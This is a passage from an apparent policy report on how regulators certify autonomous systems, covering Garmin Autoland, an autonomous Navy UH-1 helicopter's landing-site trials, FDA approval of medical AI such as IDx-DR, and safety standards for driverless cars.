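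Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator's chief executive said the pilots had left the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and didn't know why the aircraft had lost pressure. They also couldn't keep some of the system's functions on and take back the rest. They monitored it and were ready to take over.

Autoland did what its makers had promised, but its announcement was false because the software had no way to report that the pilots were awake and had decided to let it land the aircraft. The false message did little harm that day, and FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* mentions only initial confusion. The event is weaker evidence for Autoland than the headlines implied, since two qualified pilots were supervising. It was still the only recorded real-world activation when Daleo (2026) reported on the system that October in *More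 Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, and one success is little evidence of how often the system would work. The case for Autoland therefore rests on the analysis and test flights behind its certification.

### A helicopter that picks its own landing site

Airports are easy to define, but a helicopter that resupplies troops has to land in fields, clearings and desert, where someone has to judge each site from the air. In 2017 Aurora Flight Sciences, under a contract from the Office of Naval Research, fitted a UH-1 helicopter with sensors and software that could make that judgment. The FAA let it fly only under an experimental certificate and with a qualified helicopter commander on board.

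In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu asked whether the Navy's existing process could have cleared Aurora's autonomous UH-1 helicopter to choose landing sites. Navy and Marine crews use a checklist that covers the site's size and slope, wind, elevation, an escape route and engine power. The software covered all but elevation and engine power. From about 200 feet, it scanned the ground with a laser for a clear circle 10 metres in radius, with another 10 metres to the nearest obstacle. Aurora's contract allowed a slope of no more than 3 degrees, half the UH-1's actual limit, and required the helicopter to detect a case 18 inches high. If anything moved into the site during the approach, the helicopter had to break off and fly its escape route.

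The researchers treated six flights in Virginia, between December 2017 and January 2018, as the developmental test. The test team scripted them, placing equipment cases around the sites and driving a golf cart into the helicopter's path. The helicopter made 33 landings without breaking a requirement. The researchers had set a pass mark of 25. If the landings were independent, the success rate in those conditions was at least 91%, with 95% confidence.

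That record leaves out some of the safety pilot's interventions. On the first flight he twice rejected a landing spot that met every requirement, once because it was too close to a road and once because it was too close to people on the ground. On another flight he took over to land nearer the senior officers waiting to see the helicopter. The software stopped searching as soon as it found a valid spot, so it could not choose a better one. The researchers listed this as a deficiency but would still have passed the helicopter, because the contract required only a valid spot.

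The operational test consisted of 15 flights at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert, in April and May 2018. Ten of them directly supported a large exercise. Marines chose the sites, and nobody had cleared the brush. The researchers also changed the standard to whether the safety pilot, a qualified commander, agreed with the helicopter's choices.

The helicopter landed itself 46 times, and the evaluator's scoresheet records objections on only two of the 15 flights. It also landed in a full brownout, when the rotors raise so much dust that the crew can't see the ground. The engineers had worried that the laser wouldn't get through dust at all.

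The helicopter's landing software failed at tasks that most pilots would find easier. Marines at a dirt runway had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, which is standard practice. The software classified the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot, so the pilot took over to let the helicopter refuel. When Marines in the field needed water, the software couldn't find an acceptable spot among the bushes, and the pilot landed there by hand. It rejected ground near any object 11 inches high, including tumbleweed that the rotors would have blown away. On the first desert flight it accepted only two of four sites, though the pilot thought a UH-1 could have used the others with care.

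None of the choices would have been unsafe, but the researchers found the helicopter neither effective nor suitable for the mission. They took the results to the senior naval officers who certify helicopter commanders, and the officers agreed unanimously that the helicopter couldn't yet make a commander's decisions.

The study has clear weaknesses. The researchers sorted the flights into developmental and operational tests afterwards, and the same pilot flew all of them and served as the standard. Aurora had built a demonstrator with deliberately large safety margins, and nobody planned to put it into service. Some of the failures look more like poor settings than a lack of judgement, because a higher obstacle limit would have opened up many of the brushy sites. A rule for sandbags would also be easy to add, but the engineers learned they needed one only when Marines put sandbags on a runway,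 and the next site could easily have contained something else nobody had listed.

### Turning a pilot's opinion into a number

The safety pilot's agreement is a subjective standard, but test pilots have long had a way to make such standards repeatable. In the 1920s and 1930s, engineers doubted they could ever write specifications for whether an aircraft was pleasant to fly. By the 1940s they had some, such as a limit on how sharply the force on the control stick could change. Test pilots use the Cooper-Harper scale to connect such measurements with pilots' opinions. The pilot flies a set task, then answers a series of fairly unambiguous questions, such as whether the aircraft was controllable and whether it needs improvement. The answers lead to a rating from 1 to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the handling is satisfactory, 4 to 6 mean the pilot can do the task adequately but the faults need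 fixing, 7 to 9 mean the pilot is working at the limit, and 10 means loss of control.

The Navy adapted the scale for automatic landings on aircraft carriers, in which the pilot doesn't touch the controls. Test pilots rate their confidence in the system, which needs a 3 or lower to pass. Costello and Xu report in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* that the helicopter's testers also used this version. The pilot gave a 5 when the helicopter flew dangerously close to trees, and a 6 on a later flight when he had to take over to avoid hitting them. These events fell outside the landing task, so they don't contradict the finding that the choice of landing sites was safe, but they show how much that finding depends on which part of the flight is scored. The team added a delay so that the software could build a better picture of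 its surroundings before the helicopter moved off, and the problem didn't recur.

Later scales for AI pilots in combat aircraft follow the same pattern. They let an experienced person judge behaviour that nobody specified, such as landing too close to a road. But a rating describes only the flight that the pilot watched, so a rating of 2 in Virginia would not have predicted the sandbags.

### Who certifies the judgement

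Flight clearances have always depended on someone else to deal with unexpected conditions. When the Navy clears an aircraft, it certifies that a qualified pilot can use it to accomplish the mission safely, but a separate process supplies the pilot. Even the Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, has an operator who is responsible for it. If it loses its radio link, it flies to a point the operator chose beforehand and lands there without assessing the ground.

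*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) describes a process for qualifying pilots that relies mostly on trust. A Navy helicopter commander needs at least 500 flight hours, 150 of them in rotary-wing aircraft, and has to complete a training syllabus and pass an oral board. Costello sat in on three boards, which typically lasted about two hours. A junior officer asked for facts such as oil-pressure limits. Senior officers then described situations from their own experience and asked the candidates what they would do. One squadron commander asked about a one-way mission with no guarantee of safe recovery, a scenario with no right answer. The commanding officer makes the final decision and has to trust the candidate to cope when things go wrong.

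If the pilot is removed, the airworthiness clearance still covers the aircraft, but nobody has vouched for the judgement that replaces the pilot's. The developmental test in Virginia could not have assessed that judgement, because it checked only what the people who wrote the contract had thought to ask for.

Costello proposes certifying what the helicopter will not do. The landing checklist sets limits within which the helicopter may choose its own actions. If it reaches a limit, it must revert to a fixed behaviour, such as breaking off the approach. Costello checked a formal version of these rules with theorem-proving software. Four naval officers agreed that the formal version was adequate for modelling how a qualified commander lands, provided its assumptions held.

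A boundary like Costello's is a good way to get safety from software that nobody can fully predict. Neogi and colleagues describe the general method, called run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex system and steps in when it approaches a limit. The monitor has to meet a higher standard than the system it watches, and its response has to bring the aircraft back to safety every time. But the boundary does little for the mission. In their example, a small delivery drone can respond by flying home, landing at the nearest prepared site, landing at the nearest unprepared one, coming down immediately or hovering. All five responses protect people, but none delivers the package. Similarly, a helicopter that turned back from every site would stay within Costello's boundary without ever bringing the Marines water.

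### Examinations for machines

Pilots' judgement is approved through examinations, and Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, has proposed adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. A candidate for a pilot's licence passes a written test, answers an examiner's questions and then flies with the examiner, who can introduce a simulated engine failure or a change of destination. A machine could face a similar progression, from routine tasks to problems it hasn't met before. The Air Force has also looked at the idea. Costello describes a 2016 study that the Institute for Defense Analyses did for the Air Force's research laboratory. The study found traditional testing deficient for systems that use machine learning and concluded that their performance needs monitoring throughout their service life.

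An examination has an advantage over a specification because the examiner can ask about anything, including sandbags. But the examiner sees perhaps two hours of flying and infers a great deal from it, because people who have one flying skill usually have the related ones. Someone who can land a helicopter in a dust cloud will certainly recognise a row of sandbags as a marker, so nobody needs to test for it. That inference fails for the UH-1, which landed in the dust but did not recognise the sandbags. A machine may do very well on the hard parts of an exam designed for people and fail at something so easy that the examiner never thought to include it.

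Machines have some advantages as license candidates, since they can take thousands of simulated examinations and a pass applies to every identical copy until the software changes. Human examinations are less predictive than the objection implies, or the Navy wouldn't also require 500 hours and a commander's trust. But a longer examination helps only if its questions cover the situations that matter, which was the difficulty with the specification. Licensing fits poorly with FAA policy, which, according to Airways, holds that AI is a tool and that people should avoid treating it as a human.

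### Rules for machine learning

Costello and colleagues suggest training on images to help the helicopter distinguish a thin bush from a small rock. That might well fix the problem in the desert, but it would make approval harder. In conventional code, a reviewer can find the line that compares an obstacle's height with 11 inches. A neural network trained to recognise bushes has no such line, because what it learned is spread over very many numerical weights. AIAA says that tracing requirements into an AI model may be impossible. The FAA accepts the point, writing in *Technical Discipline*, a page on machine learning, that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

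The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in writing a replacement. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to the regulations for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). EASA also published a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026.

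In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels. Level 0 gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions, level 1 assists a person, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. For learned systems, the evidence shifts from the code to the data. Applicants have to show how they selected and labelled the training data, whether the data represents the conditions of use, and whether the model still performs on inputs it hasn't seen. They also have to keep monitoring the model in service.

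EASA still focuses on the intended function and wants evidence that the system performs it "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". But its suggested questions for applicants go beyond an ordinary equipment approval. They include what decisions the system could influence, what it should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions. If a regulator had asked Aurora what the helicopter should not be used for, the regulator might have learned about the problem with brush before the Marines did. An applicant can still declare a narrow function, though, and the regulator can then approve the system only for that function.

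The FAA's main statement on AI is its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024. Under the roadmap, the agency would work within the existing safety framework, introduce AI gradually, and treat systems that have finished learning differently from those that keep learning in service. A system that has finished learning is easier to approve because the version that flies is the one testers examined. The roadmap gives no dates. In its own roadmap, EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, according to Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*.

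## Medical AI and approval for both safety and effectiveness

Civil aviation authorities mostly let the applicant define the purpose of a piece of equipment, while medical regulators also have to decide whether that purpose benefits patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence of both safety and effectiveness before a company can sell a new drug or a high-risk device, and the same device law covers software that analyzes medical scans. The agency requires far more evidence for some products than for others, and few makers of medical AI have run a trial that measured patient outcomes.

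### How effectiveness became a legal requirement

From 1938, US drug companies had to show only that a new product was safe. Then thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In response, Congress amended the law in 1962 to also require "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug worked. When the FDA applied the new standard to drugs already on sale, it judged roughly 1,000 of some 3,400 ineffective. Congress extended the effectiveness requirement to medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured many women.

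Medicine needs an effectiveness requirement more than most fields because buyers can't easily judge whether the product works. An airline can measure how much fuel an aircraft burns, but a patient who recovers can't tell whether the treatment helped, since many illnesses pass by themselves, and a single doctor sees too few cases to be sure. A useless treatment or test can also harm patients by replacing a good one.

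The legal standard for devices is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device is effective if using it as directed will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. It is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. Safety therefore depends on how well the device works, and an implant that does nothing can't be safe because no benefit offsets the risk of surgery. Evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled studies, though the FDA may accept weaker evidence, such as trials without matched controls. For full approvals, the U.S. Code also requires the agency to consider whether regulatory controls after sale could reduce the data needed before approval.

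### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. If a similar device is already on sale, a company can usually seek clearance under 510(k), named after a section of the law, by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to the older one, called the predicate. Under FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device that isn't equivalent falls into class III, the highest-risk class. If the device is new but its risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, which asks the FDA to create a new device type with its own rules. Class III devices generally need full approval, for which the company has to show that its own device is safe and effective.

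*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) groups 903 AI-enabled devices by how they had reached the market by August 2024. Two were exempt from review, and the rest divided as follows.

| Route | What the company shows | Usual clinical evidence | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance by equivalence | The device matches one already on sale | Often bench tests or stored patient data; the law doesn't require a trial | 877 (97.1%) |
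| Classification of a new type | The device is safe and effective under rules the FDA writes for the type | Usually a clinical study, if bench tests can't settle the matter | 22 (2.4%) |
| Full approval | The device itself is safe and effective | Normally well-controlled clinical studies | 2 (0.2%) |

Equivalence passes gaps in the evidence from older devices to newer ones. If a new program marks the same lung nodules as an older one, and nobody ever tested whether the older one helped patients, then nobody knows whether the new one does either. But the route makes sense when the first device of a type had a good trial, because repeating the trial for every competitor would add little. So a lot depends on how the FDA reviews the first device.

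### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best if it starts before the patient notices the damage. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR is software that lets primary care clinics screen for this damage. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and within seconds the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that the patient should test again in a year. No doctor reads the images. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

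The decision rested on a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Between January and July 2017, the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the company away from it until the end. The trial was close to an operational test because typical users ran the system in ordinary clinics. But the company paid for the study, and its own people helped design it with advice from the FDA. Military rules wouldn't have allowed the company that role.

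The researchers checked the software's results against a more thorough examination. Certified photographers took a second set of pictures of every patient, in stereo and covering more than twice as much of the retina as the first, and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three experienced graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin scored each eye on a standard severity scale without seeing the software's results, and the majority score was used. Patients counted as having more than mild disease if they scored level 35 or above or had swelling at the centre of the retina.

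The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had the disease by this standard and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. The first proportion is the sensitivity, which engineers testing the search drone would call recall, and the second is the specificity.

| | Target set in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval | Level the formal test had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% |
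| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% |

(The results differ slightly from the raw counts because the researchers adjusted them. Partway through, they had begun recruiting patients with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases.)

Both results beat their targets, but the true sensitivity could still be below 85%, because its interval reaches down to 81.8%. The formal test only required the researchers to rule out 75%. A trial with a good chance of ruling out 85% would have needed about 2,000 patients with the disease instead of 198. Another 40 patients had no complete grading from Wisconsin. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

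An almost identical version had reached 97% on a set of laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop partly to novice photographers and partly to the stricter standard, since the graders in the laboratory study had seen only the same flat images as the software.

### Why the reading centre's answer counts as correct

The trial judged the software against the Wisconsin graders, who served as its reference performer. They were a much tougher standard than a working doctor. In earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same severity scale. If the trial had used one of those specialists as the standard, it would have counted many of the software's correct findings as false alarms.

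The grades also matter because doctors act on them. Major trials of diabetes treatment had used the same centre's gradings, and specialists' guidelines base a patient's care on severity. People with no disease or mild disease come back in a year, and people with more severe disease see a specialist, who considers treatment. The trial's dividing line is therefore where care changes. There is good evidence that finding the disease early saves sight, so the FDA could accept accuracy as a stand-in for benefit without waiting years to see who went blind. Many medical decisions, such as which of several casualties to treat first, have no such agreed answer.

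The standard covers only one disease, diabetic retinopathy. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. The trial didn't count these results as errors. The label warns that IDx-DR doesn't look for glaucoma, but a patient who hears that the eye test was fine may well skip the examination that would find it.

According to the FDA's decision summary, included in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the agency worried most about missed cases, but retinopathy progresses slowly and a later test may catch a case the first one missed. A false alarm only sends someone to an examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. Among the trial's patients, 72.7% of those the software flagged had the disease, and 95.7% of those it cleared didn't. These percentages depend on how common the disease is among the people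 tested. About one in four of the trial's patients had it. In a clinic where one in ten did, fewer than half of the people the software flagged would have the disease. Patriot's alarms were untrustworthy for the same reason when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

The decision also set requirements for competitors. The rules for this type of device, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, require clinical data under the expected conditions of use, including how much results vary with the operator and the camera, and tests of whether the operator training works. Innolitics lists a rival system from AEYE Health, cleared in 2022, under the same type, so the company had to submit clinical data even though it used the equivalence route. The equivalence route can therefore still require strong evidence if the FDA writes demanding rules at the start.

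### From accuracy to patient benefit

An accurate test only helps patients who take it and are then treated. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye screening to 100%. This result measures completed screenings rather than effects on eyesight.

Research on breast screening has come closer to measuring the benefit itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested the whole screening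 service with the software in it, much as the Pentagon tests a unit equipped with a system.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 32. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group had more cancers detected without a higher rate of false alarms, and radiologists had less reading to do. This is strong evidence that the service found more cancer. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have affected the woman's health, and a service that finds more of those will also have a higher sensitivity, even though finding them does only harm.

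The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a woman has had a clear result. They include cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It does establish that AI-supported screening isn't more than 20% worse on this measure, which is what the researchers set out to show.

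The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. Interval cancers differed by only 11, with about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers at the start. Most of the extra cancers found must therefore be either tumours that the next screening would have caught, in which case the women gained time, or tumours that would never have caused harm. The sensitivity gain held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules, which is mildly reassuring because the confined kind are the most likely to be harmless. The number of cancers at the next round of screening would be better evidence of which kind the extra cancers were.

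Nobody has shown that AI-supported mammography screening reduces deaths. The result also comes from one product in a country that uses two readers per mammogram and, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, screens most women every 18 months to two years. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same software would replace less work and might add more, or less, to what the radiologist finds.

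### A sepsis alarm that failed elsewhere

Hospitals sometimes adopt a model based on its maker's own figures. More than half of US hospitals had the Epic Sepsis Model, which scored inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, also supplies the software that runs patient records in many US hospitals. In 2021, outside researchers tested the model on the records of a large hospital system in Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures.

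Suppose seven patients in a hundred develop sepsis. The model would alert staff to 18 patients, of whom about two would have sepsis, and it would miss the other five cases. Doctors who answered every alert would make about 16 unnecessary visits, and if they relied on the model to find sepsis, they would be late for most cases.

The FDA had not reviewed this model, so its failure is better evidence of what happens without a regulator, when each hospital would have to run its own validation and few do. It is not evidence against the approval routes. Epic has since redesigned the model. A prospective test at a handful of ordinary hospitals, modeled on the IDx-DR trial, would very probably have exposed the problem before thousands of wards relied on the alarm.

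### How many cleared devices have been through a trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials supporting each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, and three (0.2%) to a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured accuracy.

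The count is probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, and their list contains none run solely in one country outside the United States. It omits the Swedish mammography trial, although the software tested there, Transpara, has FDA clearance. The count also misses devices whose accuracy was studied on old scans, because researchers rarely register such studies. Windecker and colleagues used a broader definition and found some clinical performance study for 505 of their 903 devices (55.9%). Another 218 (24.1%) were reported to have had none, and the rest were unspecified. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised.

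Even with generous allowance for missing trials, the proportion is small. That may not matter much for many of these products. Software that outlines an organ to save a radiologist ten minutes needs to draw the outline correctly, and an outcome trial would be a waste of money. The shortage of such trials is more serious for software that changes who gets treated.

Recalls provide some evidence on whether limited testing has consequences. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for devices cleared by equivalence in general. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

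Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in a different sample before adjusting for other factors. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences between the devices, the link became uncertain. Whether the software came with hardware mattered much more, and recalled devices often had reports of people using them in ways the maker hadn't intended. A recall may also concern a faulty cable or a label. These studies suggest that clinically untested devices tend to need correcting more often, but they don't show that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

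### Changing a model after approval

A pacemaker stays much the same for years, but a developer can retrain an AI model every month, and any retraining may improve it on average while making it worse for some patients. Ordinarily, a company must return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. IDx-DR's authorisation included a protocol for identifying such changes. Later filings for the device show how little evidence can support an update. For a 2021 update, Innolitics lists software and usability tests and a reference to the 2018 trial, but no new clinical data. For a 2022 change to the algorithm, the developer tested the new version on an existing set of images.

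The FDA now also allows companies to get changes approved in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what effect it expects. The agency reviews this plan along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. For example, a maker of retinal software might plan to add a second camera and commit to releasing the new version only if it does at least as well on 500 new patients whom Wisconsin has graded.

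A plan for software updates can let performance decline if its test compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose a company may release any version that is no more than two points less sensitive than the one before. Five updates could lower sensitivity from 87% to 77% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one in the original trial prevents this. Replacing the test images from time to time also helps, because a developer who keeps reusing them will end up fitting the model to them.

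### Monitoring after sale

US manufacturers must report adverse events to an FDA database, and doctors may do so voluntarily. This works better for a device that overheats than for one that misses a tumour, because the doctor who finds the tumour two years later may not know that software read the earlier scan. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has had no central way to track how they perform in hospitals. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the agency contracted for a surveillance system in December 2026.

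The FDA may come to rely much more on monitoring. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, which can take any question and give different answers to the same one. Testing every possible input is impossible, so the FDA is considering assessing these devices roughly as hospitals assess doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical work. This approach resembles the proposal to license autonomous aircraft by examination and has the same weakness. The clinical evidence could range from old patient records to a randomised trial, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before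 sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

None of this is policy yet. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. Replacing evidence gathered before sale with evidence gathered afterward would be reasonable only once the monitoring exists, and the surveillance contract is a few days old.

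### Are outcome trials too slow for software?

Developers argue that trials of effectiveness are too slow and too large to require for approval. The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, by which time newer versions of the software were on sale. Confirming the 12% reduction in interval cancers would take far longer, because a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would need about 1.2 million women. Delay also harms patients, as industry groups emphasize. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could hold up useful tools and discourage investment.

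The arithmetic is a good argument against demanding proof of better outcomes for every version of every product, but a poor one against testing with patients at all. The IDx-DR trial enrolled its patients in seven months, and the FDA decided three months after the company applied, which is hardly slow even for software. Accuracy was a sufficient measure for IDx-DR because earlier research had connected the grade to treatment and the treatment to saved sight. Without that connection, as with a sepsis alarm whose value depends on how nurses respond, accuracy is not enough and somebody has to measure the outcome.

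An old trial can still be useful after the software is updated. The Swedish researchers tested a way of organising screening in which software decides how many radiologists look at each mammogram. Much of that result can apply to a later version that matches or beats the old one on the same mammograms, provided radiologists still use it in the same way. This also relies on equivalence, but the original version has been through a proper trial.

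Abulibdeh and colleagues instead attribute the shortage of trials to financial incentives. Investors value a young company by whether it has clearance, and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they help. A company that ran a large trial would spend money and risk a bad result for little reward. If so, faster trials wouldn't change much by themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. A product could then reach patients early, and its maker would still have a reason to find out whether it works.

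## Driverless cars and the careful human driver as a standard

Medical regulators could judge eye-screening software against expert graders because doctors already treat patients according to those grades. Driving has no such graders, so regulators compare driverless cars with a human driver, and they disagree about how good that driver should be. They also compare almost entirely on crashes, although a driverless taxi's mission is to take passengers where they want to go without obstructing other road users.

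### Who approves the driver

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards. They cover features such as brakes, lamps and crash protection, and none requires a test of whether a car can drive itself. A company that adds sensors and software to an ordinary car therefore needs no federal finding that the software drives well. It needs an exemption only if it leaves out equipment that the standards require. Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, received an exemption in July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years (Fischer, *Green Lights and Red Flags*, 2026).

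The states decide whether a car may drive with nobody at the wheel, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) found that their rules vary widely. In California, a company needs a permit from the motor vehicle department to run driverless cars and another from the utilities commission to charge passengers. Washington, DC, doesn't yet allow cars without a driver, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

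European authorities test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, the EU regulation on EUR-Lex also requires the manufacturer to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk, because these systems are too complex to assess by tests alone.

The United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules took the same approach in June 2026, when it adopted the first global regulation on automated driving. The manufacturer must write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk), run an audited safety management system, and monitor its cars in service. The requirements for the driving itself contain no numbers. One says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail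 tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

The regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The wait is therefore longer than the period of about a month reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A parallel text covers countries such as the United States that certify differently, and each decides whether to put it into national law.

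NHTSA wants something closer to a driving test. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer can know with certainty whether its vehicle passes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends. In September the agency was still drafting its first request for comments, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*. A fixed test can leave things out, as the Navy helicopter's contract left out sandbags, but a regulator may find it harder to say that a safety case has failed than that a vehicle has failed a test.

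### The careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a reference performer in law. The transport secretary must publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer with them than without them. Nobody can authorise a vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves those principles. A consultation on ten draft principles closed in September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The UN regulation sets the same standard, "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

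The phrase comes from criminal law. In Britain, a motorist commits careless driving by driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applies that standard after the event, to one person and one set of facts, and can hear arguments about what a careful driver would have done. An authority approving a driverless car has to apply it in advance, to every situation the car might meet.

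Nobody has precisely defined the careful human driver standard. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), Britain's Department for Transport reviewed what people meant by it and found that most described behaviour rather than crash rates. The department grouped the answers under vehicle control, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions, and proposes to test for those. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, a driver good enough to enter the training course for driving examiners. Proposed UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers use a list of behaviours, a model of a reference driver or both, as long as they explain how they apply the concept.

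### From a crash to a pass or fail

A reference model defines a careful driver's behaviour precisely enough for an engineer to calculate it. An earlier UN regulation on motorway lane-keeping systems, No. 157, contains a simple one. If an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and another car pulls into its lane at 70 km/h, the model driver starts to react once the other car has drifted further sideways than cars normally wander. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and moving to the brake takes another 0.75. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach about 0.77 g, which is hard braking.

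An automated car is closing at 8.3 metres per second on another car that cuts in ahead of it. In the same position, the model of a careful human driver would lose 9.6 metres of the gap before the brakes come on, 4.5 metres while the braking builds up, and 2.4 metres before the two speeds match, so it needs about 16.5 metres to avoid a crash. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the model driver avoids it, so a system that hits it fails. At 12 metres the model driver crashes too, so the system can be excused.

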